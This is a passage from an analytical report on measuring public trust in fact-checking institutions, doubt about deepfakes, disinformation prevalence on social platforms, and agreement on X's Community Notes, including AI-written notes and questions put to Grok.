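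Election results provide a check on political polls that factual surveys lack. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, warned that fake respondents and AI-simulated surveys would add to pollsters' difficulties. The votes were in a week later, and Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, reports that the polls captured the direction of the election but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. No election will reveal how many people truly believe that the MMR vaccine causes autism. The nearest substitute is to ask a smaller random sample the same anchor questions face to face, perhaps once a year, with no screen for respondents to consult. People may answer differently in front of an interviewer, so the two surveys need not match. But if the online gap narrows by 8 points while the face-to-face gap stays the same, the pollster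 has good reason to suspect the online answers before announcing that the country agrees on more.

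## Measuring trust in the institutions that check facts

A shared way of checking facts matters most when people disagree. If supporters of rival parties name different unemployment rates, they can settle the argument quickly if both accept the statistical agency's published figure. Survey questions about facts show what people believe, but not which sources would change their minds. To learn that, a pollster has to ask whether people trust the institutions that check facts.

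### Naming the institution

A measure of trust in the institutions that check facts should cover the agencies that publish official statistics, the officials who certify elections, courts, scientific bodies, news organisations and fact-checkers. It should also cover AI chatbots, because some people now use them to check facts. When AP-NORC asked Americans in the summer of 2026 where they generally go first to check news about the midterm elections, 4 percent named a chatbot and 3 percent a federal agency. 37 percent named an internet search, which now often begins with an AI-written answer.

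Most long-running polls ask about something much vaguer, such as "the media". In September 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) put trust in national news organisations at 62 percent. A Gallup poll that month put trust in the mass media at 33 percent (Fischer, 2026, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*). When Gallup (2026) asked about newspapers and television news separately in June, the figures were lower still.

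| Question (2026) | All (%) | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least some trust in local news organisations (Pew Research Center) | 75 | 69 | 81 | 12 |
| At least some trust in national news organisations (Pew Research Center) | 62 | 50 | 73 | 23 |
| A great deal or fair amount of trust in the mass media (Fischer) | 33 | 22 | 50 | 28 |
| A great deal or quite a lot of confidence in newspapers (Gallup) | 17 | 10 | 23 | 13 |
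| A great deal or quite a lot of confidence in television news (Gallup) | 14 | 7 | 17 | 10 |

The answer options explain much of the difference. Pew counts people who have "some" trust, whereas Gallup's June figures leave out people with "some" confidence. Including them raises confidence in newspapers from 17 to 52 percent and widens the partisan gap from 13 points to 34. Neither cut-off is wrong, but publishing only one affects how divided the country appears.

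When asked about "the media," people also answer about whichever outlets come to mind. In a March 2026 poll by the survey company SSRS (2026), 28 percent of Republicans and 7 percent of Democrats named Fox News as their main source of news. A Republican who says she distrusts "the media" may be thinking of outlets other than the one she watches. YouGov (2026) avoided this problem by asking about 48 major outlets by name. It found that trust had declined for most of them, although both Pew and Gallup found trust in news rising that September.

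"The courts" is just as vague. In Gallup's June poll, 52 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats had high confidence in the Supreme Court, compared with 22 and 13 percent for the criminal justice system. The Supreme Court mostly decides what the law means, while trial courts decide what happened, so the question about the criminal justice system is closer to the factual baseline. It would be better still to ask whether people would accept a particular product of an institution, such as the monthly jobs figure, their county's certified vote count, or a trial court's finding that a video is authentic.

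### Trust and trustworthiness

People who stop trusting an institution that has become unreliable are showing good judgement, so a fall in trust weakens the shared factual baseline only if the institution still deserves to be trusted. A pollster therefore needs to measure the institution's accuracy separately. For a statistical agency, the measure could be the share of its first monthly estimates that fall within the stated margin of error of the final figure.

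| Trust afterwards (%) | Accuracy afterwards (%) | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90 | People have stopped accepting a good source, so the baseline is weaker |
| 45 | 60 | People have noticed a real decline, and the fault lies with the agency |
| 60 | 60 | Nobody has noticed the decline, and shared error becomes more likely |
| 75 | 90 | More people accept a good source, so the baseline is stronger |

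A survey that measures only trust cannot distinguish the first two rows, and it would show no change in the third, which may be the most dangerous.

The accuracy measure has to come from outside the institution, or at least from records it cannot easily adjust. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects its monthly job count once a year against unemployment-insurance tax records, which cover nearly all employers. Election officials can compare a certified result with a hand count of a random sample of ballots. Two fact-checking organisations can rate the same claims without seeing each other's verdicts. Courts are harder to check, because appeal courts usually overturn verdicts for legal errors, not factual ones.

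*Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders, 2026) reports that thousands of federal employees have been fired or have left since Donald Trump returned to office. The government now has far fewer statisticians, and experts have warned that the quality of its data could suffer. Some of the lost trust could therefore be a reasonable response to these changes.

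SSRS asked about trust and accuracy separately. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who tend to trust federal statistics fell from 53 to 47 percent, and the share with high confidence in them fell from 27 to 20 percent. The shares who agreed that the statistics are generally accurate (42 percent in 2026) and who called the agencies honest and professional (35 percent) did not change significantly. People may have lost trust in the government more than in the accuracy of its numbers. But a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed about accuracy, and may never have thought about it. Baird, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *False and Misleading Information*, a review for the British government, list eroded trust in science, media and public institutions among the harms of false information, but note that researchers have no standard framework for measuring such harms.

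### Trust in official information, news and AI

AP-NORC surveyed 1,036 adults between July 29 and August 10, 2026, and asked how much they trusted federal government information on various topics. Since 2024, the share answering "a great deal" or "quite a bit" had fallen from 25 to 15 percent on jobs and unemployment, from 22 to 13 percent on elections and politics, and from 26 to 16 percent on health care. Each sample has a margin of error of about 4 points, so these drops are too large to be chance. Trust in federal agencies as a source of information about the government fell from 18 to 11 percent, the largest drop among 15 sources, according to USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026).

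Trust in science has slipped as well. In September 2020, 63 percent said they were very or extremely likely to accept something as fact if scientists had verified it. By 2026, only 49 percent said so. The figure for information "based in data" fell much less, from 66 to 60 percent. Many people apparently still respect data but are less willing to rely on experts to interpret the data for them.

AI has not filled the gap so far. AP-NORC found that only 9 percent were highly confident in the reliability of information from AI, chatbots or search results, and only 20 percent thought AI-generated information was easy to check. Only 7 percent highly trusted what chatbots say about the government, the lowest figure for any of the 15 sources. These figures count against the theory that chatbots will give rival parties a common referee. But people who use AI are more positive. The Decoder's *More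 people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026) reports international figures from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, showing that 44 percent of active users trust AI-generated news. People's stated trust in AI can also differ from their behaviour, as in the experiments where people followed a chatbot's wrong advice and became more confident. A trust survey should therefore report users and non-users separately, and test whether people accept a chatbot's answer.

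Trust in the news media rose, unlike trust in the government. Pew's figure for national news organisations went from 56 to 62 percent between September 2025 and September 2026, with gains in both parties. Gallup's rose from 28 to 33 percent, which Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, attributes mainly to Republicans, whose trust jumped from 8 to 22 percent while Democrats' slipped from 51 to 50. Gallup's partisan gap therefore shrank from 43 points to 28 in a year. But Democrats' trust had been as high as 76 percent in 2018, so part of the longer-term narrowing comes from Democrats losing trust. The gap in trust has the same weakness as the gap in beliefs, since it can narrow because doubt has spread or because agreement has returned.

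Trust in news is trending down outside the United States. The Reuters Institute surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories for its 2026 report, and trust fell in 29 of them. The average of 37 percent was the lowest since the series began in 2015, according to the University of Oxford, with the sharpest declines in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru. One country's politics cannot explain falls in 29 places at once. AI is one possible common cause, but so are social media, inflation and general disappointment with governments, and the average does not show which is responsible.

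### Why trust follows the party in power

Americans' trust in federal agencies depends heavily on who is president. The table shows the share who trusted federal agencies' information about the government at least a moderate amount, according to AP-NORC.

| | September 2020 (Trump) | Summer 2024 (Biden) | Summer 2026 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans (%) | 48 | 26 | 49 |
| Independents (%) | 35 | 37 | 41 |
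| Democrats (%) | 56 | 72 | 41 |
| Partisan gap (points) | 8 | 46 | 8 |

The agencies' staff and methods did not change enough to explain swings of 23 and 31 points in two years. People seem to treat "federal agencies" as part of the president's team. In 2026, 55 percent said the president's political beliefs have a lot of influence on the information the government provides, but only 26 percent said the same of the agencies' employees. Official statistics are further removed from the president, and trust in them seems less affected. SSRS found Republicans and Democrats about equally likely to trust them (53 and 50 percent).

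Between 2024 and 2026, the parties swapped positions on trust in federal agencies, which an analyst tracking only the size of the partisan gap would mistake for convergence. The remaining 8-point gap is within the margin of error. The result also depends on the cut-off. If we count only people with a great deal or quite a bit of trust, Republicans barely moved (from 8 to 9 percent) while Democrats fell from 30 to 12 percent, so by this measure almost all of the decline in trust is among Democrats.

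These swings make the raw trend nearly useless as a signal of AI's effect. If AI lowered trust by 2 points a year, enough to be a serious problem within a decade, a single election could hide the decline or make it look ten times larger. Comparing years when the same party held the presidency removes much of the swing. Republicans trusted federal agencies as much in 2026 as in 2020, under the same president, but Democrats' trust was 15 points lower. That 15-point fall is more interesting than the 31-point one, but it still isn't evidence about AI, because Trump's second term has been harder on the agencies than his first and the 2020 poll took place during a pandemic. Ruling out the change of government as the cause requires a comparison with people or institutions it did not affect.

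Trust in some kinds of information depends less on who wins elections. Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders report that roughly six in ten Republicans, Democrats and independents have little or no trust in federal information on vaccines, even though the parties disagree on every other topic in the survey. High trust in certified election results fell from 65 to 44 percent among Democrats after 2024, but rose only slightly among Republicans, to 29 percent in 2026, even though their candidate had won.

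The timing of a survey matters even when the president hasn't changed. Pew's figure for trust in national news fell from 67 percent in March 2025 to 56 percent that September, before the 6-point rise that made headlines in 2026. A yearly survey should run in the same month each time, and nobody should read much into one year's change.

### Measuring general doubt

Trust questions measure how people feel about sources overall, but general doubt concerns particular reports. The best way to detect it is to show people authentic and fabricated items and record how often they reject the authentic ones.

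Many experiments already show people real and AI-made pictures, but they usually report only overall accuracy. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports that 165 people sorted images into real and AI-generated with 54 percent accuracy. If half the images in such a test are real, that score could come from gullible people who accept 90 percent of the real images and spot 18 percent of the fakes. It could also come from people who doubt nearly everything, accepting only 18 percent of the real images and spotting 90 percent of the fakes.

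The invented example below shows what a pollster should report instead.

| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic items accepted as real (%) | 80 | 65 |
| Fabricated items accepted as real (%) | 40 | 24 |
| Overall accuracy (%) | 70 | 70.5 |
| Truth sensitivity, d′ | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Authentic items wrongly dismissed (%) | 20 | 35 |

People now dismiss more than a third of genuine items, up from a fifth. Accuracy and truth sensitivity have not changed, so a report based only on those measures would miss this shift.

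A picture can be authentic while the claim attached to it is false, as when someone posts a real photograph of an old flood as if it were today's. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an experiment that separated the two by pairing both true and false claims with both human-made and AI-generated images. A survey of general doubt should also separate them, by asking half its respondents whether the event happened and the other half whether the picture is real. Someone who correctly recognizes an illustration as AI-generated can still be wrong about the event if they then refuse to believe the true story beside it.

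Image quality also affects how certain people feel. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people felt somewhat or very certain of 51.8 percent of their answers about original images, 38.3 percent about images that had been transmitted online, and 22.7 percent about re-digitised copies. People mostly see news pictures in such degraded forms, so a test that uses only pristine originals would understate their doubt. Pollsters also have to keep the mix of formats the same from one survey to the next, or a change in file quality will look like a change in public trust.

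A survey that tests whether people can spot fakes can itself make them doubt authentic items. Warning people about deepfakes can make them disbelieve authentic political videos without making them better at spotting fakes, and a survey in which half the items are fake is a kind of warning. Pollsters can check for this effect by randomly assigning respondents to versions with different shares of fakes, such as a tenth and a half. If people dismiss many more authentic items in the half-fake version, the version with fewer fakes is a better guide to how they behave outside the survey.

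People's political views can matter more than the picture or the technology. In March 2024, an Israeli news presenter shared a recording that supposedly caught Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, ordering soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators found that it was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed the comments on the post and found that people generally distrusted the recording, but mostly because its message clashed with their political views. Only 10.3 percent of comments mentioned AI. People who distrusted it for political reasons were right that it was fake, but the same reasoning would have led them to reject a genuine recording with the same message. To tell splitting from general doubt, a test therefore needs equal numbers of authentic items that embarrass each side, and separate results for each party.

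### Politicians who call real evidence fake

The liar's dividend can be written as a probability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as an inference that a viewer makes about a recording: the more common people think fakes are, the more credible a denial becomes. Its analysis also takes account of digital signatures, which record where a file came from. In a simple version, let f be the share of such recordings that viewers think are fake and s the share of genuine ones that carry a signature, and assume that nobody can sign a fake. The chance that an unsigned recording is fake, and so the deniability it offers, is

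L = f ÷ (f + (1 − f) × (1 − s))

If viewers think 10 percent of damaging recordings are fake and nobody uses signatures, L is 10 percent. If 80 percent of genuine recordings carry signatures, L for unsigned recordings rises to 36 percent, and if 95 percent do, it rises to 69 percent. The growing doubt about unsigned recordings would then be justified, so a pollster should report signed and unsigned items separately. A survey can also ask people how many recordings in a hundred they think are fake. If their estimate is far above what investigators find, their doubt is excessive.

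The best-known experiments on whether politicians benefit from such denials are by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natalia Bueno, whose 2024 paper reports five studies with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians, some from text and some from video. They then saw the politician falsely call the story fake, apologise or not respond. According to Williamson's summary in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, falsely calling the story fake won more support than apologising or staying silent, among voters of different parties, but worked less well against video.

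The more important result for the factual baseline is that these false denials did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal, and generally did not reduce trust in the media. Some voters seem to have supported the politician while still believing the story, so a poll of support for the politician would measure loyalty rather than doubt. The experiments are good evidence that lying can help a politician, but weak evidence that a single lie makes people doubt true reports.

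The protection that video gives may not last. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) point out that this explanation of the video result assumes that people readily believe what they see. Most people had seen few convincing fake videos when Schiff and her co-authors ran their studies, but that is no longer true. The experiment is therefore worth repeating every year. If denials began to work as well against video as against text, that would be direct evidence that AI had made real footage easier to dismiss.

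Courts face the same tactic under stricter rules. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) describes how a commander on trial at the International Criminal Court could claim that the audio in a genuine video of an unlawful order was cloned. The claim can help him procedurally even if the judges don't believe it, presumably because the prosecution must then spend time and money proving that the video is real. Judges and jurors are unlikely to settle such disputes just by looking or listening, since *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a large cross-country study in which people often did no better than chance at telling AI-made images, audio and text from human-made ones. Courts could help measure the problem by recording how often a party claims that evidence is AI-generated and how often an expert finds it genuine. A rise in failed challenges per hundred cases with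 audio or video evidence would be a good indicator of growing doubt.

### What people do

People can use a source more even as they report trusting it less. Although trust in federal agencies fell between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who get information about the government from them at least once a day rose from 8 to 12 percent, returning to its level in 2019 and 2020, according to AP-NORC (2026). SSRS found no significant change in the share who had used or talked about federal statistics for any purpose (40 percent in 2025, 39 percent in 2026). People may check a source more often because they distrust what they hear about it, or because they have no alternative.

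Some questions about behaviour are poor measures of change. AP-NORC asks whether people have ever used a federal government website to look something up, and 62 percent said yes in 2026, compared with 64 percent in 2024. Someone who last did so in 2015 and has since lost all faith in the government should still answer yes. Asking about the past month would be much more sensitive to change.

Website traffic doesn't depend on people's memory, but AI makes it harder to interpret. If a chatbot reads the statistical agency's page and gives its user the unemployment rate, the user has relied on the official figure without visiting the site. Only 4 percent of people who get news from chatbots regularly click through to the sources, according to The Decoder. Human visits could therefore fall while reliance on official statistics grows, and automated visits could rise sharply whether or not the public's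 reliance changes.

A better measure would be whether both sides use the same numbers when they argue. Researchers could choose ten official figures each quarter and collect the news stories and speeches that mention them, half from sources with mainly Republican audiences and half from sources with mainly Democratic ones. They would record how often each side accepts the official figure, disputes it or replaces it with another. If the share that accept it fell from 90 to 60 percent on one side only, the shared baseline would be splitting, even if polls of trust had not yet changed.

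The number of active fact-checking organisations measures how much checking is available, not how much the public trusts it. The Reporters' Lab at Duke University counted roughly 440 projects worldwide in 2025, slightly fewer than the year before. The count is easy to update and allows comparisons between countries, but it gives equal weight to a national newsroom and a two-person website. It also depends on funding. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it would end its paid fact-checking programme in the United States and switch to Community Notes, in which users write and rate the corrections. A fact-checker that closes after losing such a contract may still have had the public's trust.

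The census would be more useful if it also recorded each organisation's staff, monthly number of checks and main sources of income. Researchers could also measure demand by asking people in each party whether they had read a fact-check in the past month and whether they accepted its verdict when it went against their side. The acceptance rate is probably the most valuable of these figures, because a fact-checker whose verdicts persuade only the party they favour adds little to a shared baseline, however many checks it publishes.

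## Measuring what people see on different platforms

People have to come across a report before trust can affect whether they accept it. Two neighbours can now spend the same evening on their phones without seeing any of the same items. Researchers can measure how many news sources people have in common, whether the audiences of different sources hold different beliefs, and how much of what each platform's users see is false. They can also study how people check facts in public, using the corrections that X users attach to posts and the questions they ask Grok.

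### Why a gap between audiences proves little

A difference in beliefs between two platforms' audiences can come entirely from who uses each platform. Suppose a survey asks people for their main source of news and whether they believe a certain false claim. Wherever they get their news, 60 percent of party A's supporters and 20 percent of party B's believe it. If A's supporters make up 70 percent of a video app's audience and 30 percent of a news website's, and B's supporters make up the rest, then 48 percent of the app's audience believe the claim, compared with 32 percent of the website's. That 16-point gap could be mistaken for evidence that the app misleads its users.

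A pollster can test for this by reweighting both audiences to the same mix of parties. When each is weighted to half A and half B, belief is 40 percent in both and the gap disappears. Reweighting only adjusts for traits that the survey measures, so the survey should also cover age, education and interest in politics. Any gap that remains could still exist because people who already doubt official sources look for a platform where others doubt them too. Gaps also open when people switch platforms, as shown earlier, so proving that the platform is the cause takes an experiment, or at least a survey that follows the same people before and after they join.

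The gap by main news source is still worth publishing, since it shows where a false belief is most common. The survey should also ask about every source a person uses regularly, because asking only for a main source hides how much audiences overlap.

### How many sources the parties share

To measure source overlap, a researcher needs the share of each party's news use that goes to each source. If aₖ is that share for source k among A's supporters and bₖ is the share among B's, then

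overlap = min(a₁, b₁) + min(a₂, b₂) + … + min(aₙ, bₙ)

The overlap is 100 percent if both parties' supporters divide their news time the same way, and zero if they have no source in common. Suppose party A's supporters spend 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of their news time on a cable channel, a video platform, a local newspaper and a podcast, and party B's supporters spend 10, 30, 20 and 40 percent on the same sources. Adding up the smaller of the two shares for each source gives an overlap of 70 percent.

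That overlap figure depends on what counts as one source. If the two parties' supporters watch entirely different channels on the video platform, the true overlap is 40 percent. Researchers should therefore count publishers or accounts rather than platforms. A chatbot is harder to classify because it is a common source only if it gives everyone the same facts, which researchers have to test separately.

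The same formula can compare two platforms, using the share of each platform's news views that goes to each publisher. In either case, overlap can rise because both groups have started using the same unreliable source, so overlap needs to be measured alongside accuracy.

### How much of what people see is false

The most thorough recent attempt to measure the prevalence of online disinformation is SIMODS (Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically), a European project run by fact-checkers and researchers. The project's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, published by Science Feedback, covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain during October 2025.

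The team started with about 100 search terms per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half were neutral, such as "Zelensky" or "Covid-19". The other half often appear in misleading posts. Some of these, such as "vaccine side effects", also appear in honest posts, while others, such as "climate scam", mostly don't. The team collected about 3.3 million posts with around 18 billion views. It then randomly sampled 20,000 posts per platform and language, and used a language model to remove celebrity gossip, sport and other irrelevant material.

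They then drew 500 relevant posts per platform and country in a lottery weighted by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to come up as one with 10,000. Weighting makes the sample resemble what users saw instead of what people posted. One professional fact-checker in each country judged every post, and a second judged a random fifth of them without seeing the first one's verdicts. The two agreed 85 percent of the time and settled their differences by discussion. The project defines prevalence as

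prevalence = false or misleading posts ÷ (false or misleading + credible + unverifiable posts)

Unverifiable posts are mostly opinion. The formula leaves out abusive posts and "borderline" posts, which support a misleading narrative without stating an outright falsehood. A wider measure of "problematic" content adds both groups to the numerator and the denominator.

| Platform | Prevalence, October 2025 (%, with 95% interval) | Problematic content (%) | AI-made share of false posts (%) |
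|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0 (22.6–27.5) | 43 | 24 |
| Facebook | 14.9 (13.2–16.8) | 34 | 7 |
| YouTube | 12.3 (10.6–13.9) | 27 | 19 |
| X | 10.6 (9.0–12.2) | 32 | 4.4 |
| Instagram | 7.7 (6.5–9.2) | 16 | 2.6 |
| LinkedIn | 1.0 (0.5–1.5) | 4 | 0 |

The 25 percent figure for TikTok covers only posts about contentious public subjects, so it does not mean that a quarter of all TikTok videos are false. It also leaves borderline and abusive posts out of the total. When they are included, false posts make up about 19 percent of the sample.

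Health accounted for 43 percent of the false posts, and the most common message was that diet or folk remedies can treat major diseases. Supporters of any party might believe that, so much of this material seems more likely to spread the same errors across parties than to divide their supporters. To measure whether it divides them, researchers would need to know which party's supporters saw which posts. Public view counts don't show that, or whether anybody believed the posts.

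The project also examined the 50 accounts with the most views for each platform and language. Fact-checkers classed an account as low-credibility if it had shared at least two false or misleading posts. Low-credibility accounts made up about 34 percent of the top accounts on TikTok, 26 percent on X and 2 percent on LinkedIn. The rule penalizes accounts that post often, since two errors in 500 posts count the same as two errors in five.

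On X, low-credibility accounts got about 10 times as many interactions per post as credible ones, relative to follower count. The ratio was about 4 in the first SIMODS measurement, in spring 2025. Science Feedback sees this gap as a sign that algorithms amplify misleading content. But provocative posts may also attract more replies and shares regardless of how a platform ranks them, and the ratio can't distinguish between the two explanations.

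### What keyword sampling does to the figures

A random sample of everything people post would avoid the problem of choosing search terms. The team asked all six platforms for one under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that gives researchers a right to some platform data, but only LinkedIn supplied it. TikTok and YouTube gave access to research tools that can search by keyword or date but cannot draw a random sample. X rejected the request, so the team used a commercial tool that collects its search results. For Facebook and Instagram, they used a library provided by Meta, which covers mainly larger accounts. LinkedIn probably carries much less false content than TikTok, but the 25-fold difference between their figures is not exact because they come from different kinds of sample.

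The choice of search terms affects measured prevalence. Suppose neutral terms find posts with 900 million views, 10 percent of them on false posts, and loaded terms find posts with 100 million views, 60 percent of them on false posts. Measured prevalence is then 15 percent. If fact-checkers add enough loaded terms to double the views found that way, it rises to 19 percent, although nothing on the platform has changed.

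Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the spring 2025 data in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*. They repeatedly drew new lists of search terms at random from the original list, kept the posts that matched, and recalculated prevalence each time. On TikTok, sampling error alone gave a range of 17.9 to 22.6 percent. Allowing for the choice of terms widened it to 12.6 to 25.5 percent. Disagreement between fact-checkers had a much smaller effect, mostly raising the estimates slightly. The ranges for Facebook and Instagram barely changed, but only because the team had no record of which search term had found each post there, so estimates for those platforms may be just as sensitive to the choice of terms.

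This affects the main finding about change, that TikTok's prevalence rose from about 20 percent in spring to 25 percent in October. If the only uncertainty came from sampling posts, the margin of error on the change would be about 3.4 points, and the 5-point rise would be real. If two separate teams had each written their own list of search terms, the margin would be about 9 points, and the rise could easily be due to the lists. The true margin probably lies in between, because the project used the same search method both times and some of the error cancels out. In France, TikTok's figure fell from about 43 percent to 39 percent over the same period, so the increase came from the other countries.

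Keeping the same list for years also causes a problem, because it will miss the new words that come with new rumours. As with survey questions, the solution is to use a fixed set alongside a rotating one. A yearly random sample from each platform would be better still.

### How much of it AI made

In the October measurement, the fact-checkers recorded for the first time whether a false post contained AI-made images or video. On TikTok, 25 percent of the posts in the prevalence calculation were false and 24 percent of those were AI-made, so about one in 17 posts was both. On YouTube it was about one in 43. More than half of these false, AI-made posts on each platform were about health. In one YouTube video, an AI-generated "Dr. Isabela Navarro" in a white coat claimed that honey raises men's testosterone. The video had 61,700 views and no label.

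Across all platforms, only 16.5 percent of the AI-made false posts carried a visible label. Science Feedback also gives figures of 14 percent for TikTok, 1.8 percent for Facebook and 0.9 percent for YouTube. These are probably each platform's labelled posts as a share of all the AI-made false posts in the sample, since they add up to about 16.5. They can't be each platform's own labelling rate, because an overall rate can't be higher than every rate that goes into it.

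The measured shares of AI-made content are minimum estimates, because the fact-checkers judged images and video by eye and did not try to identify AI-written text. As fakes become harder to recognise, fact-checkers will miss more of them, so the measured share could fall while the real one rises. The team could estimate how many they miss by mixing some known AI-made videos into the posts that the fact-checkers judge, then raise the measured share to correct for the misses.

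### Community Notes as a record of agreement

Prevalence estimates depend on the verdicts of a few professionals, but X's Community Notes system, which Meta has since imitated, shows whether ordinary users with different politics accept the same correction. X publishes the notes and ratings. In October 2026, Wack and Warren analysed a release containing 3.1 million notes and 235 million ratings going back to January 2021 (*Fact-check?*, 2026).

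A volunteer writes a short note with sources, and other volunteers rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Winning a majority is not enough for X to display it. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give the formula that X's algorithm uses to predict each rating:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

Here μ is the overall average, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and fₙ is how strongly the note appeals to one viewpoint. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness to people of all viewpoints, and X displays a note only if iₙ is high enough. The algorithm works out viewpoints from how people have rated past notes, without asking about their politics. According to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), these viewpoints closely match the left-right divide.

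Suppose the average rating is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, all raters are equally generous, and left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1. Left-wing raters give one note an average of 0.9 and right-wing raters give it 0.1. The formula fits those ratings with fₙ at −0.4 and iₙ at zero, so the note gets no credit for its popularity on the left. Both groups give a second note 0.7, so its fₙ is zero and its iₙ is 0.2. When fitting real ratings, the algorithm also penalises large values of iₙ five times as heavily as large values of fₙ, so that it credits a note with general helpfulness only when viewpoint can't explain the ratings.

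Each displayed note is therefore a small piece of evidence that people who usually disagree have accepted the same correction. They could agree on a mistake, but a study cited in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) judged 97 percent of the notes it examined about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate.

X displays few of the notes that people write. It displayed 10.0 percent of the 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024 that Chuai and colleagues studied. In the October 2026 release, 8.5 percent of notes had helpful status. About a fifth of all notes say that a post is accurate, and X's rules do not allow it to display those. Excluding them, the share with helpful status was 10.6 percent.

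*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that raters on X's Community Notes reached a consensus, for or against, on 11.5 percent of notes, while the rest stayed at "needs more ratings". Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, report that 54 percent of notes with that status have fewer than 10 ratings, which is roughly the minimum for display. Over half of the undecided notes may therefore have attracted too little attention, so the undecided share should not be treated as evidence of political disagreement.

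This also makes trends hard to interpret. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful had broadly declined since May 2024. The decline could mean the two sides agree less, or that volunteers are writing more notes than others have time to rate. A better measure would count only notes with, say, at least 10 ratings from each side.

Agreement can also be short-lived. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2 percent of displayed notes later lost their helpful status and disappeared, which left only 7 percent of all notes on display. Many ratings arrived once a note became visible. People who shared the writer's viewpoint became more supportive, while people with the opposite viewpoint became more negative and contributed substantially to the disappearances. Notes on posts about health or politics were especially likely to disappear.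 The title of *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) suggests that a small number of people may have an outsized influence on whether notes stay on display.

An analyst should record the status of each Community Note after a fixed period, such as 30 days, and not just whether X ever displayed it. The share of displayed notes that later disappear is also a useful measure of division. If that share rose from 30 to 45 percent while the number of ratings per note stayed the same, the two sides would be disagreeing more often about corrections they had both first accepted.

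### How AI-written notes change the record

In September 2025 X began letting AI programs propose notes, though ratings by human volunteers still determine which ones it displays. Within about a year the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86 percent, according to Miller and colleagues. In June 2026 X's own AI writer produced 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of displayed ones. More people now see corrections, but the figures on notes have become a less reliable guide to how far the two sides agree.

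X designed its AI writer to write notes that volunteers will agree on. One model picks out posts that are likely to end up with a displayed note. Another, trained on what volunteers found helpful in the past, writes drafts, and other models reject those that seem likely to fail. After a note is submitted, a deletion model checks its ratings every minute and can withdraw a poorly rated note after as few as three ratings. The success rate could therefore rise because the software has become better at choosing uncontroversial posts and withdrawing failed notes, even if volunteers are no more willing to agree than before.

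The share of notes that reach helpful status also depends on how the notes are written, so it can change without any change in the public. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026, 14.1 percent of AI-written notes reached helpful status, compared with 9.0 percent of human-written notes and 1.8 percent of "collaborative" notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. At these rates, if people write 1,000 notes and AI writes none, 9 percent reach helpful status. Adding 1,000 AI-written notes raises the share to 11.6 percent, and adding 1,000 collaborative notes as well lowers it to 8.3 percent.

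Li and Bakker found signs that AI-written notes also affect the two sides differently. They built an AI writer that published 1,614 notes on X from November 2025 to January 2026, and compared the ratings of these notes with those of human-written notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI-written notes scored about 10 points higher among both centrist and left-leaning raters, but only about 1 point higher among right-leaning raters. The gap between left and right grew from about 3 points on human-written notes to about 11 on AI-written ones, which a count of successful notes would not show.

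The simplest safeguard is to publish separate figures for notes by people, by AI and by both together, and to count the notes that AI writers withdraw as failures. But even the figures for human notes are no longer independent of AI, since volunteers may leave the easy posts to the software and write about harder ones. X could get a cleaner measure by showing the same 200 old notes to a new random group of raters from each side every year. Because the notes would stay the same, any change in the ratings would have to come from the raters.

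### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Many X users ask Grok under a post instead of waiting for a note, as some did after the Minneapolis shooting. Renault and colleagues, cited by Wack and Warren, counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, a rival chatbot, between February and September 2025. Grok's requesters leaned Republican and Perplexity's leaned Democratic, so the count for one chatbot could rise or fall because one party's supporters switched chatbots.

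The public may not rely on an AI's answers even when it receives many requests. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from its first months on X, between March and May 2025. Users asked it to verify something in only 17.8 percent of these exchanges, and the typical answer had 44 views. In the sample, 76.8 percent of users asked only once. This probably underestimates how many people return, because the researchers had only a sample of Grok's replies, and someone who asked ten times could appear in it once.

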